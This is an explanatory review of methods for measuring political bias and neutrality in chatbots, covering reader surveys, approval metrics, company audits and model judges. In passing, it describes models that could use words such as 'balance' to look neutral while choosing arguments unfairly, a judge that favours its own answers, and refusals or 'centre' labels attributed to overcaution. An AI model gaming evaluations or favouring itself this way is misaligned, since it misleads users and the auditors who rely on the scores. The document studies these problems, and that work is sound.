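Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford University used readers' perceptions to compare chatbots. They asked 24 language models questions on 30 political topics, such as whether the United States should abolish the death penalty. Americans then compared the answers without knowing which model had written them. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 people made 180,126 evaluations, or about 18 each.

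Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, people thought nearly all the models leaned left. They perceived the most slant in OpenAI's models, about four times as much as in Google's, which came closest to neutral. Republicans saw more slant than Democrats did, but Democrats also saw a left-wing slant in models from seven of the eight companies.

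The hostile media effect could explain why Republicans saw more left-wing slant in the answers than Democrats did, but not why Democrats saw any. If Democrats had assumed that the answers were hostile to them, they would have reported a slant to the right. When people say that a text favours their own side, their judgement is harder to dismiss as partisan.

Readers thought an answer about the death penalty from a model by the Chinese company Alibaba leaned left. It recommended abolition and argued that human life is always valuable, but did not mention victims' families or whether executions deter crime. Readers judged a Google model's answer neutral. It gave strong arguments for both sides and said there was no widespread consensus.

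When Westwood and his co-authors also told models to take a neutral stance, people perceived less slant in the answers and rated their quality higher. Harrison notes that the new answers contained more words such as "balance", "complex" and "sides". Such caution is reasonable on the death penalty, where people can agree about the facts and still disagree about punishment. But a model could learn to use these words to appear neutral while still choosing its arguments unfairly.

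The ranking of companies by perceived slant can change quickly. In *AI's Political Architecture*, published by Free Systems, Hall reports a new round of the survey with models available by late summer 2025. Respondents now saw the strongest left-wing slant in Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, although Musk had promised to make it politically neutral. Republicans, Democrats and independents all rated unslanted answers higher for quality than slanted ones, including those that favoured their own party.

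Perceived slant is a useful measure, but a refusal to answer could get a perfect score without helping anyone.

### Maximum equal approval

Stray and colleagues avoid this problem by asking whether people on both sides of an issue approve of an answer. Participants rated their agreement with the statement "I approve of this AI response" on a five-point scale, which the researchers converted to numbers from 0 (strongly disagree) to 1 (strongly agree). An approval score of 0.68 is therefore an average rating, not the share of people who approved.

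Let $s_1(y)$ and $s_2(y)$ be the average scores that the two sides give to an answer $y$. The answer with maximum equal approval is

$$y^* = \arg\min_{y \in \mathcal{P}} \left| s_1(y) - s_2(y) \right|$$

where $\mathcal{P}$ is the Pareto frontier. This is the set of answers that cannot be beaten, meaning that no other answer scores higher with one side and at least as high with the other. The formula picks the answer from this set with the smallest gap between the two sides.

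Without the restriction to $\mathcal{P}$, an answer that both sides strongly disliked, scoring 0.10 with each, would beat one that scored 0.70 with one side and 0.72 with the other.

The next table illustrates the calculation using the study's average scores as if they all came from a single question. Models wrote the default answers without instructions about balance. GPT also wrote one answer for each side, and a balanced answer with a short paragraph for each side.

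| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Gap | Beaten by another answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.01 | No |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.01 | Yes |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.06 | No |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.07 | Yes |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.11 | Yes |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.12 | No |
| GPT, conservative | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.26 | No |
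| GPT, liberal | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.28 | No |

Of the five unbeaten answers, the balanced one has the smallest gap in approval between the two sides, so it has maximum equal approval. Grok's default answer is just as even, but the balanced answer scores 0.08 higher with each side. Claude's default is less even than Grok's, yet both sides prefer it. A test that measured only the gap would therefore miss how much the two sides approve of an answer.

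### How the study worked

Stray and colleagues chose 20 American policy issues, including abortion, gun control and school vouchers. For each issue, they adapted ten questions, nearly all from Reddit posts, ranging from neutral to strongly worded on either side. Each question had eight kinds of answer, making 1,600 answers in all. The researchers limited each answer to about 150 words and removed formatting such as bold text, so that people would judge the content rather than the layout.

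Each of the 7,434 participants read four answers, on four different issues, without knowing which model had written them. They rated every answer on seven statements, for a total of 208,152 ratings.

The researchers sorted people by their position on each issue, not by party. This matters because most participants gave a mix of liberal and conservative positions. For example, a conservative who opposes the death penalty counts as an opponent on that issue.

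On every issue, at least one answer scored above 0.60 with both sides. The balanced answer was unbeaten on 17 of the 20 issues and had maximum equal approval on 12. The default answers from GPT and Gemini came next, with three issues each. Grok's default answer was unbeaten on only one issue and never had maximum equal approval.

Grok's small average gap is also partly misleading, because opposite leanings on different topics largely cancelled out. Its answers were more popular with liberals on abortion and affirmative action, and with conservatives on deportation and taxing the wealthy. Articles slanted in opposite directions can give an outlet a centre rating in much the same way.

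"Maximum" here means the best of the eight answers that people read. Nobody knows how much approval a better answer might get. The balanced answer also benefited from instructions designed for this purpose, so its success does not show that GPT is more neutral than the other models. GPT's default answers had the largest liberal lean of the five.

The method also needs someone to decide what the sides are. Stray and colleagues chose two for each issue and suggest a rule for cases with more. If an answer has room for four positions, it should include the view of any like-minded group that makes up at least a quarter of the population. The rule replaces an editor's judgement about which ideas are reasonable with a count of the people who hold them. It could exclude a sensible minority view or include a popular one that is factually wrong.

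### When readers reject balance

On both sides, approval of the balanced answer averaged less than 10% below approval of an answer written entirely from that side's point of view. The drop was much larger on some issues, including 14% among liberals on moving money from the police to social services and the 26% among conservatives on abortion mentioned earlier.

Stray and colleagues attribute conservatives' low approval to the mere presence of the other side's paragraph, but paragraphs of equal length may not be equally convincing. If the paragraph against abortion made a weak case, opponents of abortion had a legitimate complaint. Researchers could test this by having committed opponents write that paragraph. If conservatives' approval remained low, Stray and colleagues' explanation would be much stronger.

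Some people reject balance in principle. One participant objected to a balanced answer on school vouchers because "There are not two sides of this coin". Such comments were rare. Readers gave the balanced answers a very low rating only 4% of the time, and they complained of false balance in about a tenth of those cases, or roughly four readings in every thousand. This count would miss readers who were only mildly annoyed.

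A more common complaint, made by 45% of readers who strongly disliked the balanced answers, was that the answers were one-sided or unbalanced, even though both sides got the same space. This resembles the hostile media effect. Some of these readers may have noticed weaker arguments for their side, but probably not all of them did.

People in the study agreed almost as strongly that an answer was fair when it presented both sides as when it argued only for theirs. The average difference was at most 2%. Many readers seem to think that an answer is fair if it agrees with them. Stray and colleagues also found that ratings of approval, fairness, bias and trust rose and fell together, which suggests that the questions largely measure one general reaction. Asking readers whether an answer is fair, instead of whether they approve of it, would not be enough to fix the problem.

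These ratings are informative when the two sides' scores are compared. A partisan may call an answer that favours their side fair, but opponents will mark it down. High scores from both groups show at least that people inclined to find fault with the answer still rated it well.

### Approval and accuracy

Stray and colleagues accept that people can approve of a wrong answer, and their definition covers only disputes about values. They also argue that few political disputes are purely factual, because people disagree about which sources to trust and because facts about a policy's consequences can change what people want.

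That second point makes the restriction harder to apply. If facts and values are so closely connected, an answer to a value question will usually contain factual claims. Whether to raise the minimum wage is partly a question of values, but any useful answer has to include claims about jobs and prices.

They also expect that if an answer misleads readers in favour of one side, people on the other side should notice and approve of it less. They cite research in which partisan motives helped people check facts. This is plausible when a false claim hurts one side and people on that side recognise that it is false. For example, if an answer said school vouchers cost twice as much as they do, informed supporters of vouchers would object. But if the error concerned a detail that neither side knew or cared about, nobody would lower their rating.

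Accurate information can also reduce approval. Suppose good research showed that vouchers had hardly any effect on test scores. Including that finding might annoy parents who had hoped for an improvement, so a developer who wanted equal approval would have a reason to leave it out. Stray and colleagues recognise a similar danger in defining neutrality as never persuading anyone. They write that an AI that met this definition would have to hide the facts most likely to change people's minds.

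The study did not test whether participants preferred accurate answers, but their comments are not encouraging. Among people who rated a balanced answer highly, 88% praised its respectful or neutral tone and 66% its balance. Only 13% mentioned factual accuracy, and 3% mentioned evidence. For default answers, 24% mentioned accuracy and 10% evidence. Readers may take accuracy for granted, and a 150-word answer has little room for evidence. Even so, training a model on such ratings would probably teach it more about tone than about accuracy.

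Pursuing neutrality on every question carries risks. In Free Systems, Hall recalls that in February 2024 Gemini was asked whether Musk's memes or Hitler had done more harm to society, and answered that it was up to each individual to decide. Google soon fixed the problem. Hall argues that models should set out the competing views when a question depends on values and state the answer plainly when the evidence is overwhelming. This is sensible, but someone must first judge which kind of question each one is, before anyone collects ratings.

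Feroz and Kunst, who did not select their headlines for accuracy, warn that the same rewriting technique could make readers more receptive to false claims. They recommend checking the facts first and reframing only what passes. They also say that removing the cues that provoke distrust does not make an account more accurate or less slanted.

The restriction to value questions is a serious limitation for news. Much reporting is about what happened, who did it and why, and an article that both sides like can still get these wrong. Maximum equal approval is more useful for explaining a policy debate or choosing between two accurate descriptions of the same event.

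### Influence without falsehood

In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) studied how a chatbot's account of history affects readers. According to AlphaGalileo's *AI’s hidden bias*, it could influence their opinions even though it was accurate and nobody had told the chatbot to persuade. The researchers attribute this to subtle differences in framing that come from biases in the model. The effects were modest, but Daniel Karell, the study's senior author, says they could add up for people who often ask chatbots for facts.

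Approval ratings might not reveal this kind of influence, because readers on both sides can like an account equally while it shifts their views in the same direction.

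## Audits of deployed models and the reliability of model judges

Surveying readers takes time, and AI companies release new models every few months, so they mostly test their chatbots with a model judge, a language model that grades other models' answers. It can grade thousands of answers cheaply, but someone still has to define "neutral" for it.

These tests multiplied after July 2025, when President Donald Trump signed an order requiring ideological neutrality in the AI models that federal agencies buy. OpenAI published a test that October, and Anthropic published one in November, as the administration stepped up what Fortune (2025) calls its campaign against "woke AI". The order was not the only reason for the tests, because Anthropic had been reporting political bias results for its models since February 2025. Anthropic has also included a section on even-handedness in a system card,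 the safety report that accompanies a new model.

### Paired prompts

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that sends a model two requests on one topic from opposing sides, such as one about Democratic healthcare policies and one about Republican ones. A judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then checks mainly whether the two answers are equally helpful, with similar depth and evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would get a low score. The judge also records whether each answer acknowledges opposing views and whether the model refused.

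The test has 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, with tasks ranging from persuasive essays to funny stories. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

Claude ran with its usual system prompt, the instructions a chatbot gets before each conversation, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one. Claude's prompt included instructions to be even-handed, and Anthropic acknowledges that such prompts can make an appreciable difference. Claude's score therefore fairly describes what visitors to its website get, but its lead over GPT-5 may come partly from the prompt.

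The main score measures neutrality as equal treatment of opposing requests, which is close to what Fisher and colleagues call uniform neutrality. Anthropic also trains Claude towards other definitions. One goal is that nobody should be able to identify Claude as conservative or liberal from its answers, which is nearly the standard Sanger prefers. A model could write two strongly partisan essays, one for each side, and get the top score for even-handedness even though each essay fails Sanger's test.

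Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of answers and Sonnet 4.5 in 35%, but a higher rate is not always better. Someone who asks for a debating speech, for example, does not want a counterargument after every claim.

Refusals need a separate score because a model that refuses both requests has treated the two sides equally. Using a model judge, Anthropic measured refusal rates of 3% for Sonnet 4.5, 5% for Opus 4.1 and 9% for Llama 4.

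### OpenAI's five axes

OpenAI's judge scores one answer at a time. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, with wording that ranges from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. The judge, a version of GPT-5, looks for five faults:

- **User invalidation:** dismissing the user's political view, for example by putting the user's words in scare quotes
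- **User escalation:** repeating and strengthening the slant of the question
- **Personal political expression:** presenting a political opinion as the model's own
- **Asymmetric coverage:** favouring one side where several legitimate views exist and the user has not asked for only one
- **Political refusals:** declining to answer without a valid reason

The list combines several definitions of neutrality. The fourth fault resembles a breach of reasonable pluralism, and someone must again decide which views are "legitimate".

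Scores run from 0 (no bias) to 1. Two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Even the reference answers OpenAI prepared to illustrate the objectivity it wants score above zero.

OpenAI attributes this to a strict rubric. That may be right, but the reference answers could also be slightly biased, or the judge could be finding bias where there is none. The reference answers cannot show which explanation is correct, because OpenAI used them to check the judge while refining its instructions. It makes more sense to compare a model's score with the reference answers' score than with zero. Suppose the reference answers scored 0.05 and a new model brought the score down from 0.107 to 0.075. The score would have fallen by 30%, but its distance from the reference answers' score would have fallen by 56%.

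The models gave more biased answers to strongly worded liberal questions than to strongly worded conservative ones. The cause could be the models' politics or the questions themselves, which differ in more than their political side. For example, the liberal question about the border calls the policy racist and mentions dying children, while the conservative one describes an invasion and proposes using the military.

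OpenAI also applied the judge to a sample of real conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers show signs of political bias. Most answers are presumably about recipes, homework or computer code. If 1% of answers were about politics, 0.01% of all answers would be 1% of the political ones. OpenAI says the low figure partly reflects how rarely people ask politically slanted questions.

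### The Washington Post's test

The Washington Post found much more slant in June 2026 (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). The newspaper asked each model the questions Westwood, Grimmer and Hall had written for their survey of perceived slant, and limited answers to 30 words. A reporter then marked whether each answer contained a left-leaning argument, a right-leaning one or both.

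OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 70%, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93% of its answers. Arya, which the right-wing social network Gab promotes as conservative, gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones.

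OpenAI said it could not replicate the findings. Anthropic objected that the test does not reflect how most people use Claude, which normally has more room for context. The 30-word limit probably made one-sided answers more common, since it left no room for a model to cover the other side in a second paragraph. But Gemini usually covered both sides within the same limit, so the limit cannot explain the differences between models.

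GPT-5 had scored 89% for even-handedness on Anthropic's test, and its successor's result on the Post's test looks very different. Both results can be correct, because Anthropic's test measures whether a model helps each side when asked, while the Post's measures which arguments it offers when the user hasn't requested a side. A model could write equally good essays for and against the death penalty and still recommend abolition when a user asks whether the United States should abolish it.

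The Post's method counts an answer as balanced if it contains an argument from each side, however weak. Gemini's answer included arguments both for and against the United States conquering new territories for their resources. The other models' answers included no argument for conquest, and few people would call those answers biased for leaving it out. Ceren Budak, a professor at the University of Michigan, told Schaul that neutrality is "only one of the values" people care about.

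To check its results, the newspaper put each question to each model five times and had a small OpenAI model sort the answers. The sorting matched the reporter's decisions in 98% of cases. The proportions stayed fairly stable, so it is unlikely that the models happened to give unusual answers, but the sorting still reflects one reporter's view of which arguments lean left.

An audit can also count bias together with other faults. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions. Answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources 90% of the time, and nearly 36% contained a factual error. Because any one of the three faults counted as a failure, the 90% figure does not show how many answers were biased.

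### Grokipedia and Wikipedia

Grokipedia is an online encyclopedia written by Grok, and its owner, xAI, promotes it as more neutral than Wikipedia. Vlahos and colleagues compared the two encyclopedias' articles on 1,394 politicians who had served in government between 2016 and 2023. Four judges rated every article on a five-point scale from strongly biased against the politician to strongly biased in favour. The table shows how many articles each judge rated neutral:

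| Judge | Grokipedia | Wikipedia | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 15.2% | 34.7% | 19.5 points |
| Grok | 65.6% | 70.0% | 4.4 points |
| Mistral | 79.2% | 86.7% | 7.5 points |
| DeepSeek | 84.2% | 89.7% | 5.5 points |

All four judges, including Grok, rated Wikipedia as more neutral than the encyclopedia Grok wrote. But they differed widely on how neutral each encyclopedia is. Claude judged Wikipedia to be mostly biased, while DeepSeek judged it to be mostly neutral. All four gave the same rating to only 24% of articles, although their ratings were within one point of each other for 88%.

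Vlahos and colleagues also used experts' scores of the politicians' parties to see which politicians each encyclopedia described more favourably. Grokipedia's articles were 0.22 points more favourable on the five-point scale for each standard deviation that a politician's party was further to the economic right. The clearest pattern in Wikipedia was more favourable articles about politicians from parties that support LGBT equality, by 0.08 points per standard deviation.

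A favourable article can be fair if the politician has a good record. Comparing two articles about the same politician makes unfairness easier to detect, because the record is the same for both. If one article is much more favourable than the other, at least one of them is probably unbalanced, but the comparison alone does not show which.

### Stable verdicts and valid ones

Vlahos and colleagues worried that a definition of neutrality based on Wikipedia's own policy would give Wikipedia an advantage. When they removed the definition from the prompt, most ratings stayed the same, and only about 4% switched between favourable and unfavourable. This suggests that the wording of the definition did not cause Wikipedia's lead.

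Consistency does not show that the ratings are correct. Suppose every judge treated any mention of a corruption conviction as bias against the politician. The judges would make that mistake with or without the definition, and every time someone repeated the test.

Ratings also look stable when a judge gives nearly every article the same rating. DeepSeek rated 87% of all the articles neutral. If it had assigned ratings at random in the same proportions, about three-quarters of the articles would still have received the same rating in two rounds.

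A test of validity has to change something that should affect the rating. As with automatic scores, researchers could delete an important fact, such as a politician's main achievement, and see whether the judges' ratings change. They could also change only the name of the politician's party, which should not affect the rating. Vlahos and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet compared their judges' ratings with those of human annotators.

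### Where judges disagree

Anthropic compared its judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, with two other models. On whether a pair of answers was even-handed, Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 92% of the time and with Opus 4.1 94% of the time. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other 85% of the time, so Anthropic concludes that models are more consistent than people.

But judges can often agree by chance when most pairs pass. The six models in Anthropic's main test had an average pass rate of about 90%. Two judges who each passed 90% of pairs at random would agree 82% of the time.

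As judges, Claude and GPT-5 disagreed most about Llama 4, according to the appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude*, which covers a sample of 250 prompts. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer only said that the issue was complex and that people disagree. It also passed pairs in which both answers were helpful but one was clearly more persuasive. Claude failed such pairs, which fits Anthropic's definition better because the definition requires similar depth and evidence. A company that used GPT-5 as its judge would therefore have reported Llama 4 as more even-handed than one that used Claude.

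Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026), in *Clash of Languages*, found a larger gap between judges using an adapted version of Anthropic's instructions. They had three judges grade the same 2,419 pairs of answers. Gemini 3 Flash rated 85.9% of the pairs even-handed, and GPT-5.4-mini rated 97.2% even-handed. The kappa between these two was only 0.28, which at such high pass rates means they gave the same verdict on about 88% of pairs, compared with 84% expected by chance.

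The researchers read 12 of the disputed pairs themselves and agreed with Gemini on 11. Typically, a model had argued for a policy when asked to, but when asked to argue against it, had listed the objections and rebutted each one or written a balanced overview. GPT-5.4-mini had passed these pairs because both answers had some substance.

Judges may also favour their own answers. The third judge, Cohere's Command-A, rated its own answers even-handed 12.9 percentage points more often than the other two judges did. Gemini's and GPT-5.4-mini's ratings of their own answers were within half a percentage point of the other judges' ratings. Command-A also seems to have applied the refusal scale in reverse, since its scores tended to fall when the other judges' scores rose. Self-preference is not universal, but an audit that relies on a single judge cannot detect it.

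### Judges that choose the middle

Model judges often call a text neutral when people or outlet ratings would not. *Left, Right, or Center?* (Kennedy, Parker and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on classifying 12,000 news articles from the AllSides collection, split equally between left, centre and right. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reached 48% accuracy (kappa 0.22), compared with 33% for guessing. All the commercial models chose "centre" too often.

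Kennedy and colleagues treat this as a failure and suggest that safety training makes models overcautious. Another possible explanation is that the labels, which come from Baly and colleagues' collection, mostly follow the outlet's rating. A judge that used only the text might call many articles from left-rated or right-rated outlets centrist, as BASIL's annotators did, and Kennedy and colleagues would count those answers as mistakes.

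The second half of their study had models summarise 1,000 articles in a left-wing, right-wing, centrist or faithful style, with Gemini 3 Pro as the only judge. Gemini correctly labelled 92% to 97% of the commercial models' centrist summaries. These figures may overstate its reliability, because a judge that tends to answer "centre" will be right about most centrist summaries whatever they contain. It correctly labelled 89% of GPT-5's left-wing summaries but only 61% of its right-wing ones. GPT-5 may write weaker right-wing text, or Gemini may be worse at detecting it. A second judge or a group of human readers would help to separate these explanations.

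Comparisons with human labels avoid the problem of outlet ratings. Banik and colleagues had GPT-5 label 2,961 of the texts about Israel and Palestine that their three researchers had labelled. GPT-5's kappa with the human labels was 0.34, about half the agreement between the researchers, and it tended to label difficult cases "unbiased". On a smaller sample, in which most texts were unbiased or unclear, it matched the human label 68% of the time, but the kappa was only 0.09.

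The researchers also seemed to consider who was speaking, what the text emphasised and what it left out, while the models seemed to rely more on charged words and on which side the text described negatively. RoBERTa, a smaller model that Banik and colleagues had trained on their labels, classed the sentence "There are terrorists in my house" as biased against Palestine. It also tended to treat a quotation from a politician as the journalist's own opinion. A model judge with these tendencies would penalise an accurate report of an angry speech and pass a calm article that omitted one side's casualties.

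A central score on a political questionnaire can come from a moderate model or from one whose answers don't depend on the questions. *Navigating the digital spectrum* shows that a model that answers the Political Compass Test at random will, on average, land in the exact centre. So will one that always picks the first option, if researchers vary the order of the options.

### The language of the prompt

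Most of these tests are in English and concern American politics. Amayuelas and colleagues tested 11 models in 16 languages on 14 topics, from immigration to public transport, and found that the language of the prompt affects how neutral a supposedly neutral text is.

They did not use an outside standard of neutrality. For each combination of model, language and topic, they located what they call the neutral point in four steps:

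1. The model writes ten texts in favour of a position, ten against it and ten from neutral requests.
2. Another program converts each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. A simple classifier learns to separate the texts in favour from the texts against.
4. The classifier scores the ten neutral texts, and the average is the neutral point.

If the classifier gives a neutral text a probability $p$ of being in favour, the score is

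$$s = 2p - 1$$

A text with $p = 0.5$ scores 0, and one with $p = 0.7$ scores 0.4, so the latter leans towards the case in favour. The researchers repeated this with three programs for the second step, put the results on a common scale and averaged them.

Most of the variation (88%) was between texts by the same model in the same language on the same topic, because the ten neutral requests were worded differently. Of the remaining 12%, language accounted for 62%, topic for 26% and the choice of model for 12%. Language explained about five times as much variation as the choice of model, but only about 7% of the total.

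No language leaned the same way on every topic, so a company could not fix the effect by adjusting all of a model's Thai answers in one direction. The pattern was similar across models from different companies. On public transport, for example, the gap between Portuguese and Chinese went in the same direction for all 11 models.

Part of the effect may come from translation, since the researchers used only one translation of each prompt. To estimate how much this could matter, they swapped synonyms such as "about" and "regarding", which moved the neutral point by 0.16 units on average, compared with 0.28 for a change of language and 0.09 for a change of model. Translation would have to move the neutral point considerably more than these swaps did to explain the whole effect.

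Three people who knew the languages well rated samples in English, Spanish, Greek and Russian. Their ratings of individual texts matched the scores only loosely, with correlations of 0.31 to 0.37, compared with 0.64 between two human raters. The correlations were higher for topic averages, at 0.51 to 0.77, so the measure is more useful for comparing groups of texts than for judging a single answer.

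The neutral point is a version of the equal-distance rule in which the model writes both extremes, so the point can move even if the neutral texts stay the same. For example, if an outside scale places a model's case in favour at +4, its case against at −4 and its neutral text at +1, the neutral text leans towards the case in favour. If the case against is milder in another language, at −2, the midpoint moves from 0 to +1 and the same neutral text appears balanced.

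In every language, a judge rated the models' case against as more hedged than their case in favour, by 0.18 to 0.71 points on a five-point scale. Some of the apparent shift in neutrality may therefore be a shift in how forcefully the models argue.

### Scoring one answer or comparing two

Some of these tests score texts individually, while others compare texts that argue for opposite sides:

| Test | What it examines | What counts as neutral | What could still pass |
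|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Two answers to opposing requests | Equally good help for both | Two answers with the same omission |
| OpenAI | One answer | None of the five faults | A fair answer to one side when the other gets a better one |
| Schaul | One short answer | An argument from each side | A strong argument beside a feeble one |
| Vlahos and colleagues | One encyclopedia article | Wikipedia's policy, in eight parts | An omission the judge does not notice |
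| Amayuelas and colleagues | Thirty texts by one model | The midpoint of the model's own two cases | Two cases with the same omission |

Comparing two answers reveals unequal treatment that neither shows on its own. A short list of arguments for lower taxes may seem good until a reader sees the detailed essay the same model wrote for higher taxes.

But a comparison cannot detect a fault that both answers share. Let $q_A$ and $q_B$ be the quality of the two answers. If leaving out a fact makes each worse by the same amount $c$, the difference between them does not change:

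$$|(q_A - c) - (q_B - c)| = |q_A - q_B|$$

Suppose a city wants to limit rent increases but exempt buildings less than 15 years old. One user asks a model for the case in favour, and another asks for the case against. The first essay argues that the limit will protect every tenant in the city. The second warns that developers will stop building new flats. The exemption weakens both arguments, since tenants in new buildings get no protection and developers have less reason to stop building, but neither essay mentions it. If the essays are equally detailed and persuasive, the pair passes as even-handed, although both users have been misled.

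Scoring each essay separately might not help. OpenAI's rubric allows one-sided answers when the user asks for them, and to catch the omission of the exemption, the judge would need the city's proposal or a list of essential facts from someone who had read it.

Unequal answers can also be justified. Amayuelas and colleagues used Gemini to grade 12,318 pairs and found 14.5% of them uneven, nearly always in favour of the supporting side. The unevenness was greatest for gender, immigration and climate change. Their prompts combined fixed phrases, so a request could be for a report "opposing gender equality" or for arguments "questioning climate change". A model that added corrections to its answer on climate change would look less even-handed than one that argued both sides with equal confidence, but its answer would be more accurate.
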